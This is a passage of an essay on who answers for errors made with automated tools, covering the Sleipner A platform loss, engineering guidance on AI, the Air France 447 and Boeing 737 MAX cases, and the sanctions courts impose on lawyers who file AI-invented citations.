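The designers had used finite element analysis, in which an engineer divides a structure into small blocks and a program calculates the forces at the corners of each block and estimates the forces in between. The result depends on how well the engineer chooses the blocks. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) reconstructs those choices from interviews and internal company reports. The team had made the walls thinner to save weight, then found that the tricell walls were too long for their new thickness and shortened them by filling in the corners. This left four blocks across each wall in the model instead of six, and some of the blocks were skewed.

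As a result, the program underestimated the shear force, which pushes one part of a wall sideways past the next. Statoil's investigation found that the calculated shear was only 53% of the correct value, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991).

The engineers also overestimated how much shear the wall could resist. Collins and colleagues express its strength as the depth of water it could hold back. The wall needed to hold back 70 metres safely, so with the usual margin it should not have failed before 105. The design formulas, from a Norwegian code of 1977, predicted failure at 120 metres, but the wall failed at about 65. Steel bars half a metre longer would have increased the depth it could hold back by about 20 metres, probably enough to get the platform through that day but too little for the proper margin.

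Together, the two mistakes also made the engineers' checks ineffective. The software tested thousands of points on the structure under hundreds of loads and listed the critical ones, and the engineers used this list to decide which results to check by hand. Because the calculated force was too low and the calculated wall strength too high, the list omitted the ends of the tricell walls.

Veritec, the outside verifier, questioned the long, narrow blocks in the model. The team asked two consultants to review them and corrected some, but left those in the tricells. Their angles were off by 13 and 26 degrees, within the 45 the handbook accepted, and similar blocks had passed review on an earlier platform. Statoil had reduced its own checking to save money, and it sent Veritec only a selection of the documents.

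Wackers concludes that there was "no error", because each choice was reasonable at the time and broke no fixed rule. This is a good argument against looking for one careless engineer, but it doesn't show that nobody could have found the problem. Collins and colleagues argue that fairly simple hand calculations give most of the important figures for any structure, however complex. Two of them had worked for the firm that detailed the design, so they had some reason to stress the software's part in the failure. The replacement platform supports their point. Its engineers went back to slide-rule-era methods, and by the time new computer results arrived they had designed all of the base and built most of it.

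No one was held personally responsible for the choice of blocks. The police found no evidence of criminal negligence. One of the gas field's owners was uninsured and needed to recover its money. Only Aker Maritime, which owned Norwegian Contractors, was large enough to pay, so lawyers brought the claim against Norwegian Contractors and exempted its subcontractors. The parties settled out of court in 1997, two years after Aker had dismantled Norwegian Contractors, and the settlement did not require anyone to explain the design.

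The sinking changed how Shell oversaw another platform, Draugen, which Norwegian Contractors was building for it. On the day of the accident, the contractor told Shell that Draugen's design contained the same mistake. Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that Shell stopped work on the base for about three months while it commissioned its own analyses. From then on, Shell had independent experts test every important conclusion.

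### Guidance on AI

Engineering bodies have mostly applied their older rules on computers to AI. In 1990 NSPE's ethics board allowed engineers to seal drawings made with design software. In 1998 it considered an engineer who had bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking. The board decided that he could not ethically rely on it to offer design services.

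NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the board's opinion on AI, concerns a hypothetical environmental engineer whose mentor has retired. She uses AI to draft a report on a pollutant and to produce plans for changes to a groundwater system. She checks the report's facts against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds that the plans contain misaligned dimensions and omit safety features that local rules require.

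The board accepted how the engineer checked the report, though it criticised her for missing citations and for uploading the client's data without permission. It condemned her for sealing the plans without being in responsible charge. The board compared AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set the guidelines and constraints, challenge the AI's output, and accept it only once she understands it.

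The opinion is less clear about whether a thorough check afterwards is enough. NSPE's definition rules out reviewing documents that the engineer had no part in designing, yet the board approved a report that software had drafted and the engineer had then checked. The two may be consistent because she had gathered the information and already understood the subject. On that reading, an engineer who asks AI for a complete bridge design would have to shape the design while it could still be changed, because studying the drawings carefully afterwards would not be enough.

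The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) says that AI cannot be accountable or replace a licensed engineer's judgement. NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, adopted a statement on responsible use of AI in 2025. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) leaves responsibility for the final decision with engineers.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 limits professionals to using AI in support of their own work. In *Impatto della Legge 132/2025*, the Comitato Italiano Ingegneria dell'Informazione, a committee of the national engineers' council, warns that engineers cannot shift the blame for a mistake to AI. It recommends that they record how they used the tool, to prove that they supervised it, and warns that an insurer might refuse to pay if an engineer hid the use of AI from the client. According to Meo's *Intelligenza Artificiale*, the council has also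 supplied model forms for telling clients about AI use. NSPE's board, by contrast, found no general duty to disclose it, though it encouraged engineers to consider doing so.

The Italian committee also drafted an ethics rule that would make the engineer solely responsible for the work. The rule would make engineers easier to discipline, but a professional code cannot release a software company from liability to an injured person.

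### What makes a seal worth having

A seal is useful to the public only if the signer can find mistakes. Hand calculation helps because it reaches the answer by a different method, and a rough estimate is enough to catch a force that is wrong by half. The engineer also knows the physical laws the program uses, and so can predict roughly how a structure should behave and then measure it. At Hartford the engineers had the measurement but explained it away. A named signer also gives clients and regulators someone to question, although both failures show how easily a large project can lose track of that person.

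An engineer can check some designs without knowing how they came about. If an AI system proposes a roof truss, the engineer can calculate the forces in it with ordinary methods, even if nobody can reconstruct why the system produced that shape. The engineer loses this check when AI replaces the calculation, for example by estimating stresses from patterns in earlier designs, and there is no second method. Calculations can show that a part is too weak, but they are a poor way to find omissions like the missing safety features in NSPE's example. To notice those, an engineer has to know what belongs in the plans.

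A finished structure obeys the same physics whatever produced its design, so engineers can still load-test and measure it. But when the design comes from a system that has learned from data, they lose some of their ability to predict where the mistakes will be. Experienced users of finite element software know to distrust long, narrow elements, while a learned system may go wrong in places that no handbook lists.

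The margin for mistakes may also shrink. Martin and Delatte quote the engineer Henry Petroski, who observed in 1985 that computers tempt designers to make every part as light as the rules allow. Designers working by hand had settled for heavier structures, which could tolerate some errors. On Sleipner A, the designers specified some outer walls at 490 millimetres instead of 500. If AI makes this kind of trimming easier, engineers will need better checks to keep structures as safe as before.

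A legislature can always require a named signer, but an engineer who cannot re-derive a result can explain only why she trusted the system, like the radiologist who signed a draft without looking. She would struggle to meet North Carolina's requirement that she be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. If she cannot test the work by some independent method, the public would know from her seal whom to blame but would learn little about whether the design is safe.

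### Licensing AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, an American legal scholar, would apply the engineering model to the people who build AI. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes requiring a licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products. Applicants would complete standard training and prove their competence. Licence holders would have to follow technical and ethical rules written by the profession, and those who fell below the minimum standard could lose their livelihood.

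Sharma's main example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosis and prediction within months, some in four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested these tools and concluded that none was ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some of them. Sharma thinks licensed engineers would have hesitated to sell such products. She also wants to move control over design from companies to engineers, who could refuse to build something unsafe. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has held a similar position since 2023, though only for AI that directly affects public safety.

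The main objection to licensing AI developers is that a licence presupposes agreement about what competent work is. Structural engineers have tested formulas and building codes, though even these did not protect the Sleipner designers from error. AI developers have much less to rely on. Tobey found that American courts gave this lack of agreement as one reason for refusing to hold programmers to a professional standard. Sharma replies in effect that a profession would create the missing standards. This is convincing for the pandemic tools, because trained people could recognise their faults. It is less convincing for the newest systems. Sharma accepts that even a system's developers cannot explain exactly how it reaches its decisions, so a licensed developer could certify the data and the tests, but not each answer the system will later give.

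Large teams build these systems, so a licensing law would also have to specify who was in responsible charge of the whole product. That person would need the power to stop a release. If companies could release a product without the licensed engineer's approval, or if legislatures exempted company employees as they already exempt some other engineers, the licence would give her a duty to refuse approval but no power to stop the release.

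## Airline pilots and the autopilot

Aviation law makes one person on board responsible for the whole flight, including the hours flown on autopilot, even though a pilot whose autopilot fails may have less than a minute to work out what has gone wrong. A structural engineer, by comparison, may have weeks to check a calculation before sealing a design.

### The pilot in command

Under US rule 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), the pilot in command, normally the captain, is "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft and has the final authority over it. In an emergency, the captain may break other flight rules as far as the emergency requires. An airline rule from 1964, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), also gives the captain full authority over the rest of the crew "without limitation". Internationally, Annex 2 to the Chicago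 Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes the pilot in command responsible whether or not he or she is handling the controls.

That last provision helps explain how the rule survived automation. Captains had always let copilots fly and had remained responsible for the result, so an autopilot could take the copilot's place without any change in the law. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) says that an autopilot, satellite navigation and a flight management system now control almost everything an airliner does in the air. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist M. C. Elish, US courts have still consistently upheld the captain's responsibility.

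The captain has powers to match the duty, and can refuse to take off, disconnect the autopilot or divert to another airport. Nobody else on board may overrule these decisions. A radiologist with a long list of AI drafts rarely has that much control over her work. But the captain's authority is useful only if the captain understands what the aircraft is doing.

Elish doubts that automation leaves pilots with that understanding. She accepts that it has made flying much safer, but she objects that engineers and regulators treat the machine as safer than a person until a situation arises that it cannot handle, and then expect a person to step in at the last moment. Pilots who spend most of a flight monitoring screens lose manual skill and become less alert, so they are badly prepared to take over.

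### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic early the next morning. Searchers took almost two years to find the flight recorders. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the flight's last minutes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

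At about two o'clock the captain went to rest and left two copilots at the controls. The younger one, aged 32, was flying. He had less than half his colleague's flying hours, and the captain had not clearly said which of them was in charge.

At 2.10 ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The computers detected that their speed readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode called alternate law, in which the computers no longer block commands that would make the aircraft stall.

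An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, the angle of attack, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The copilot who was flying raised it to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft began to climb and lose speed. His colleague said they had lost the speed readings and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but not enough. Neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which is to hold a set nose angle and engine thrust until the readings return.

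Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside the range in which it could fly safely. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The younger copilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose.

By the time the captain returned, the angle of attack was passing 40 degrees. The measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the angle readings as invalid, which silenced the stall warning. When the copilot finally lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Raising the nose, which was the wrong response, stopped it. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected.

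The BEA's list of events that led to the crash consists mostly of things the crew did or failed to do, but its explanation of those events is much broader. All three pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but the copilots had never done so at high altitude, where an aircraft is harder to handle. No cockpit message indicated that the speed readings disagreed. In its safety assessment, the manufacturer had assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. These pilots lost control of the flight path at once, which also made diagnosis impossible.

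The fault was also known. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace this type of probe, and the first aircraft received the new model the day before flight 447 took off. The European regulator, EASA, had studied earlier cases of icing and decided not to make the replacement compulsory.

In theory, the crew could have saved the aircraft. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the older copilot's corrections, though imprecise, would have been enough if his colleague had followed them. Whether the pilots had a real chance to decide otherwise depends on how much weight one gives to the gaps in their training.

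### The trial of Airbus and Air France

The pilots died in the crash and could not be charged. The only defendants were Airbus and Air France. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but a higher court ordered a trial two years later, according to the Paris Court of Appeal's chronology (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). To prove manslaughter, prosecutors had to show that the companies were negligent and that their negligence caused the crash (Reuters, *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*, 2026). In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found some imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality", in the words of Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

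The prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It set out its reasons in *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d’appel de Paris, 2026). The court found four faults by Airbus:

- The cockpit displayed no general message explaining the origin of the failure, which could have helped the crew to respond correctly within seconds.
- Airbus had not yet introduced a new procedure for recovering from a stall. Experts told the court that the crew could still have saved the aircraft at 35,000 feet.
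- It had classed the loss of airspeed readings as "major" instead of "dangerous". The higher class would have allowed the regulator to order better training and the grounding of the aircraft.
- It had been slow to warn airlines about a risk it knew of.

Air France had trained its crews inadequately and had failed to learn from the icing incidents that they reported in 2008 and 2009.

Almost all of these faults concern what the pilots knew or had practised. In effect, the court convicted the companies of leaving the crew without the means to make a good decision. This is close to what defenders of human responsibility want the law to do, although the court used an ordinary manslaughter charge and no special rule about automation.

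The defence had argued that the pilots' mistakes were the only cause and so broke the causal chain between the companies and the deaths. The court rejected this outright. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes it as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". In its published reasons, the court was more cautious, describing each fault as an indirect but certain contribution to the disaster, which allows that the pilots may have contributed too.

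Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, which Reuters equates to a few minutes of revenue. The judgment is not final. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, and pointed out that the ruling contradicts the decisions of 2019 and 2023. Air France said it would appeal too. That court reviews questions of law, so it will not decide again what happened in the cockpit.

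Compensation came separately and much sooner. DW reports that Air France paid the families €17,500 per victim in 2009. Under the Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty, an airline must compensate for a passenger's death in an accident up to a fixed sum, whoever was at fault. Above that sum, it can avoid liability only by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else alone caused the loss. A family therefore does not need to prove that a pilot made a mistake.

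In September 2026, a Paris court convicted another airline, Swiftair, and fined it €225,000 for the deaths of 116 people in a 2014 crash in the Sahel, France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reported.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the crew of flight 447, whose automation stopped working, the pilots on the 737 MAX had to fight a system that kept working on false information. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. To counteract this, engineers added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, the software would push the nose down repeatedly.

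Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. If MCAS malfunctioned, Boeing expected the crew to treat the problem as a familiar fault, in which the tail moves on its own, and to cut power to the tail's motor with two switches.

On 29 October 2018, shortly after Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down. The captain countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft dived into the sea. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after an extra pilot in the cockpit suggested using the switches that cut power to the tail motor. After the crash, Boeing sent airlines instructions that mentioned these switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. When they restored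 the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 189 and 157 people respectively, according to the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court.

The captain of flight 610 had to work out in a few minutes, with several alarms sounding, that a system he had never heard of was moving the tail. Someone could still argue that he and the other pilots should have coped, because the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight survived the same fault. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the design's assumption about how pilots would respond. Boeing had tested how pilots reacted when the tail moved, but had not simulated the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. As with flight 447, the safety case depended on pilots diagnosing the problem quickly, and the manufacturer had not checked whether real pilots could.

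Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019. Before American airlines could fly it again in late 2020, Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors, and pilots had to train in a simulator.

### Who answered for the MAX

US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) during the agency's evaluation of the aircraft, not with killing the passengers, as Eckert Seamans' *Fifth Circuit Declines to Revive Criminal Case Against Boeing* describes. In January 2021 the Justice Department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance and paid about $2.5 billion, including roughly $1.8 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families.

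Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot at Boeing, was the only individual to stand trial. Prosecutors accused him of misleading the FAA about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

No one had consulted the families about the 2021 agreement, and they tried to overturn it. In October 2022, a judge ruled that the dead were legally victims of Boeing's alleged crime. Boeing then had to appear in court, where it pleaded not guilty (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Boeing Company*). In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. A lawyer for the families, writing in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), blames the blowout on Boeing's failure to keep its safety promises. The Justice Department also decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected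 the terms of the plea.

The government then asked the judge to dismiss the case, which he did in November 2025. In return, Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, Fortune (2025) reported. The Fifth Circuit refused to revive the prosecution in March 2026, and in May it declined to hear the families again, as Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. No person or company has been convicted in the United States over either crash.

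The civil claims went further. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of an Irish-born UN employee who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). His widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, heard Boeing admit full responsibility for the crash in a public courtroom for the first time, as Finn (2026) reports in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*. The jury was the third to consider damages for the Ethiopian crash and was expected to hear more evidence than the earlier two, according to Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*. The admission established that Boeing would pay, but it did not require any engineer or manager to explain why MCAS relied on one sensor.

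### Did the blame stay with the pilots?

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Flight 447 is one of Elish's main examples. The autopilot disconnected as its designers intended. She explains that under American certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Regulators certify the software alone, although in practice its safety depends on the software and the pilot working together. If the handover goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be found to have failed. American news reports in 2012 concentrated on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control", a phrase from the BEA's report, and mentioned the faulty probes much further down.

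Later events fit the metaphor less well. In France, the court of appeal blamed the manufacturer and the airline. The pilots' union SNPL, which had joined the case to oppose putting all the responsibility on the crew, welcomed the verdict (SNPL, 2026). After the MAX crashes, Boeing paid compensation, lost its chief executive and eventually accepted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash, although some American politicians had suggested that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

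Some of this fits Elish's theory. She was writing about public perceptions of blame and says that legal liability is outside her subject. She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, but allows that an egregious product defect may prevent them, as with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. MCAS was a defect of this kind. Flight 447 is a harder case for her theory because no single part of the aircraft was so plainly defective, yet the blame still moved from the pilots to the companies. That took 17 years, however, and French judges decided in the companies' favour twice during that time, in 2019 and 2023.

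The two cases also cannot show what happens to a pilot who survives, because everyone on board died. A company is an easier target when the only other people who could be blamed are dead. Elish opens her article with an operator who survived, the safety driver of an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

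The captain's legal responsibility did not protect the companies in either case. Under the rule on the pilot in command, the captain must answer for the flight, but others can be held responsible too. The draft ethics rule for Italian engineers would go further than aviation law by making the engineer solely responsible for work done with AI.

### Safeguards beyond the individual pilot

Aviation can hold captains to a strict rule partly because it does not depend on them alone. A regulator must also certify an aircraft's design before an airline may fly it. Certification failed in both cases. The probes on flight 447 exceeded the official standard, but that standard did not account for the ice crystals found at high altitude. The FAA approved the MAX without fully understanding MCAS. Congress responded in 2020 with a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move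 the flight controls without a pilot's command.

Medicine has a partial equivalent. Regulators review many AI systems as medical devices, though the American statute that Tobey describes exempts some software on the ground that a doctor can check it. Law has no similar review, so a company can sell lawyers a research or drafting tool without showing any regulator that it works.

Airline pilots also have to train and pass tests throughout their careers. In the eight months before flight 447 crashed, its captain had two simulator training sessions and two formal checks. The sessions did not cover the situation that led to the crash, but investigators could identify the gap and recommend a compulsory exercise to fill it. Doctors and lawyers usually have to take continuing education, but it rarely tests whether they can do the work when their software fails.

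After an accident, a separate body investigates without assigning blame. The BEA states at the start of its report that its only aim is to improve safety, and under European law a safety recommendation never creates a presumption of liability. This let the BEA ask why trained pilots had behaved as they did, whereas a court might have stopped after finding that they were wrong. The BEA made 41 recommendations, on subjects from stall training to cockpit displays. Its investigation also supplied much of the explanation the pilots could no longer give. The separation between investigation and blame is imperfect, because newspapers still used the report to blame the crew.

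England has had a comparable body for health care, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, since 2023. It examines few cases, and many countries have no equivalent. The legal profession generally relies on courts and disciplinary bodies, which decide whether a particular lawyer did wrong.

Aviation's other source of information is confidential reporting. NASA has run a reporting system for American pilots since 1976 and removes names from the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days, the FAA normally won't penalize it. A 2014 European regulation gives aviation staff similar protection, except in cases such as gross negligence. Reports prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them, and the French court found that Air France had handled its crews' reports of icing badly.

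In medicine, a 2005 American law keeps certain error reports out of court, but protection varies between countries and hospitals. Professional rules in most US states require lawyers to report another lawyer's serious misconduct to the authorities, but this duty mostly serves discipline. A lawyer who almost files a document containing an AI system's mistake has no comparable place to report it so that others can learn from it.

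### Flying with one pilot

European rules require airliners to carry at least two pilots, and on long flights an extra pilot lets the others take turns resting. Manufacturers including Airbus have explored a cheaper arrangement, which regulators call extended minimum-crew operations: one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other slept. A more ambitious proposal, single-pilot operations, would put only one pilot on board.

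EASA commissioned a study of both ideas and published its conclusions in 2025. The researchers could not show that leaving one pilot alone during the cruise would be as safe as current practice with current cockpit designs. A lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, and nobody would be there to notice mistakes. A colleague just woken by an alarm would need time to think clearly. EASA has therefore not moved to allow either arrangement and is now interested instead in cockpit technology that could make two-pilot flights safer.

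Both sides of the dispute over removing the second pilot can cite Flight 447. Two pilots were at the controls when the descent began, and the second did not prevent the crash. But he noticed the climb within seconds, and the BEA judged that his instructions would have been enough. If his colleague had been alone, nobody would have given those instructions. Pilots' unions oppose the change and have jobs at stake, but their safety argument does not depend on their motives. If an airline removed the second pilot, the captain would have the same legal responsibility with less help in meeting it.

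## Lawyers who file AI-invented citations

A lawyer has far more time than a pilot to catch a machine's mistake, and the check is easier. Courts in England and the United States follow earlier decisions, so lawyers cite them by name and reference number, and anyone can look the number up. Language models, which compose text by predicting likely words, sometimes produce convincing names and numbers for decisions that no court made. Lawyers call these hallucinations. Since 2023, judges have caught hundreds of lawyers filing them.

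### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

The leading English judgment, the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), deals with two cases. In one, Frederick Ayinde wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need for housing. When it did not, he asked a judge to rule that the council had acted unlawfully. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, took his case and instructed a barrister, Sarah Forey, who drafted and signed the legal grounds. She was still in pupillage, the last stage of a barrister's training.

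Forey wrote that the law required the council to house Ayinde during the review, but the statute only permits it to. She also cited five decisions that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates.

The council's solicitor could not find the five cases and wrote to the law centre on 4 February 2025. The law centre repeatedly asked Forey for copies, but she never supplied them. On 5 March the law centre sent the council a reply drafted by Forey, calling the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and refusing to explain them. Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor in charge, had approved the draft after asking only that "I" and "me" be changed to "we".

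By then the council had housed Ayinde, but it asked a judge to make his lawyers pay the costs they had wasted. Forey told the judge that she had dragged one of the cases into her document from a list she kept. The judge rejected this because nobody can research and list a case that does not exist, and he ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. No court established that she had used AI. She denied it, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in her search results without realising what they were. She had since deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice.

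In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, gave the court 45 citations in support of a procedural application. Eighteen of the cases did not exist, and many of the rest did not contain the words quoted from them or support the point they were cited for. One of the invented decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge who was reading the papers. Al-Haroun admitted using AI tools, among other online sources. Hussain had relied on his client's research without checking it. Dourou (2025) reported in *Qatar National Bank Beats £89M Claim Over Share Deal* that the claim itself failed later that month.

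### What the High Court held

The court accepted that AI is useful in litigation, for example in sorting large sets of documents. But lawyers who use it for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. Lawyers who rely on somebody else's research have the same duty, just as they do when a trainee has done the work. Hussain was therefore still responsible for checking the citations, even though his client had found them.

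Professional bodies had already published plenty of guidance, but the court thought guidance alone had failed. It told managing partners and heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) to take practical measures to make sure lawyers comply. In future cases of this kind, it will ask whether they have.

The judgment also lists the available sanctions. A judge can criticise a lawyer publicly, order the lawyer to pay costs, strike out the case or refer the lawyer to a regulator. The court expects public criticism alone to be enough only in exceptional cases. Contempt of court carries up to two years in prison, but the lawyer must have known that the material was false or not honestly believed it was true, so carelessness is not enough. A lawyer who deliberately files false material to interfere with justice can face life imprisonment in the worst cases.

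The court found that Hussain was not in contempt, because nobody trying to deceive Mrs Justice Dias would have cited a fake judgment attributed to her, but it referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). It found Forey's position worse, because she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it in a signed statement, and both would be contempt. The court still did not start contempt proceedings against her, because some of the facts were hard to settle in a summary hearing and she was very junior and apparently working beyond her competence. In proceedings against her alone, it also could not examine the people who had trained her and given her the work. Forey said that nobody had checked her written work, which her chambers disputed.

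The court instead referred Forey to the barristers' regulator and asked it to investigate how she was supervised. It referred Amadigwe to the SRA over his response to the council's letters and his choice of barrister. It cleared the law centre's paralegal, who had passed on every message and done as she was told.

Like the French court that convicted Airbus and Air France, the High Court relied on existing law. It asked what each person knew and had the authority to do. It gave little weight to scarce resources, because Forey could have checked her cases on a public website.

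### Mata, Opinion 512 and the Italian rulings

The series began in New York with *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. One lawyer researched the argument with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed it without reading the cases. The airline's lawyers and the judge could not find seven of them. When the judge demanded copies, the lawyers produced extracts that ChatGPT had also invented, and he called the legal analysis in them "gibberish". In June 2023 he imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, he based his finding of bad faith on the lawyers' "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. The penalty was therefore partly for how they behaved after the citations were questioned.

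In July 2024 the American Bar Association, whose model rules most states follow, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion is advisory and applies existing duties, including competence, confidentiality and honesty towards the court. Managers must set clear policies on which uses of AI their firm permits. How much a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not reread them all if she has tested the tool on a sample and found it accurate.

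Italian courts reached different results in 2025. In March, a Florence court dealt with a lawyer who said a colleague had found the citations with ChatGPT without telling him. The court criticised the failure to check but refused to impose a penalty for abusive litigation, because the citations only reinforced an argument the client had already made and the other side had not shown any harm. In September, a Turin court imposed a penalty over a claim written with AI's help and full of largely irrelevant citations. The litigant had to pay it, because the rule the court applied penalises the losing party.

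In October, when Italy's Law 132 on AI took effect, the administrative court in Milan sent its ruling on a lawyer's invented citations to the city's bar association. The court held that signing a text makes a lawyer responsible for it, whether the lawyer, an assistant or a machine wrote it. The English court took much the same view of Hussain.

### The count and the penalties

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of these decisions. It includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by 23 November 2026. The barrister Matthew Lee compiles a separate British list, which also includes suspected cases. It reached 100 in October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination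 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

Many of these cases involve no lawyer. When Vaquill analysed the database in October, 885 of its 1,492 American decisions concerned people representing themselves and 587 concerned lawyers. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. The median amount in lawyers' cases involving a monetary sum was $3,000.

The outcomes vary widely:

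- A California federal court denied sanctions against a lawyer who had taken a non-existent case from Bloomberg Law, an established research service, because the mistake was neither reckless nor in bad faith.
- A Florida federal court ordered a lawyer to pay costs and to talk to bar associations or law students about the experience.
- A Massachusetts federal judge barred a lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, as Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reported.
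- An Oregon case led to the largest sum against an American lawyer in the database, about $110,000. The court found that deleting the fake cases while keeping the legal claims they supported was a cover-up.
- Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. He had noticed the problem before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern.
- The Qatar Financial Centre's court held a Dubai lawyer in contempt for citing AI-generated cases, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

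Honesty often reduces the penalty. Two American appeals courts said in 2026 that they probably would have been, or might have been, more lenient if the lawyers had been open about what happened. In these cases, courts punish lawyers both for the mistake and for failing to take responsibility for it.

In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local lawyer, signed the document and said he had received it at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. Not fining him seems fair, but if courts always spared lawyers who had little time to check, firms would have a reason to send documents late.

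### Do the penalties deter?

The programmer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that hope naive. Vaquill counted 4 American decisions involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The worldwide figures have recently begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Some of this fall may disappear, because Charlotin adds older decisions as he finds them. His database held 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), but subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves more than 900 for the earlier years.

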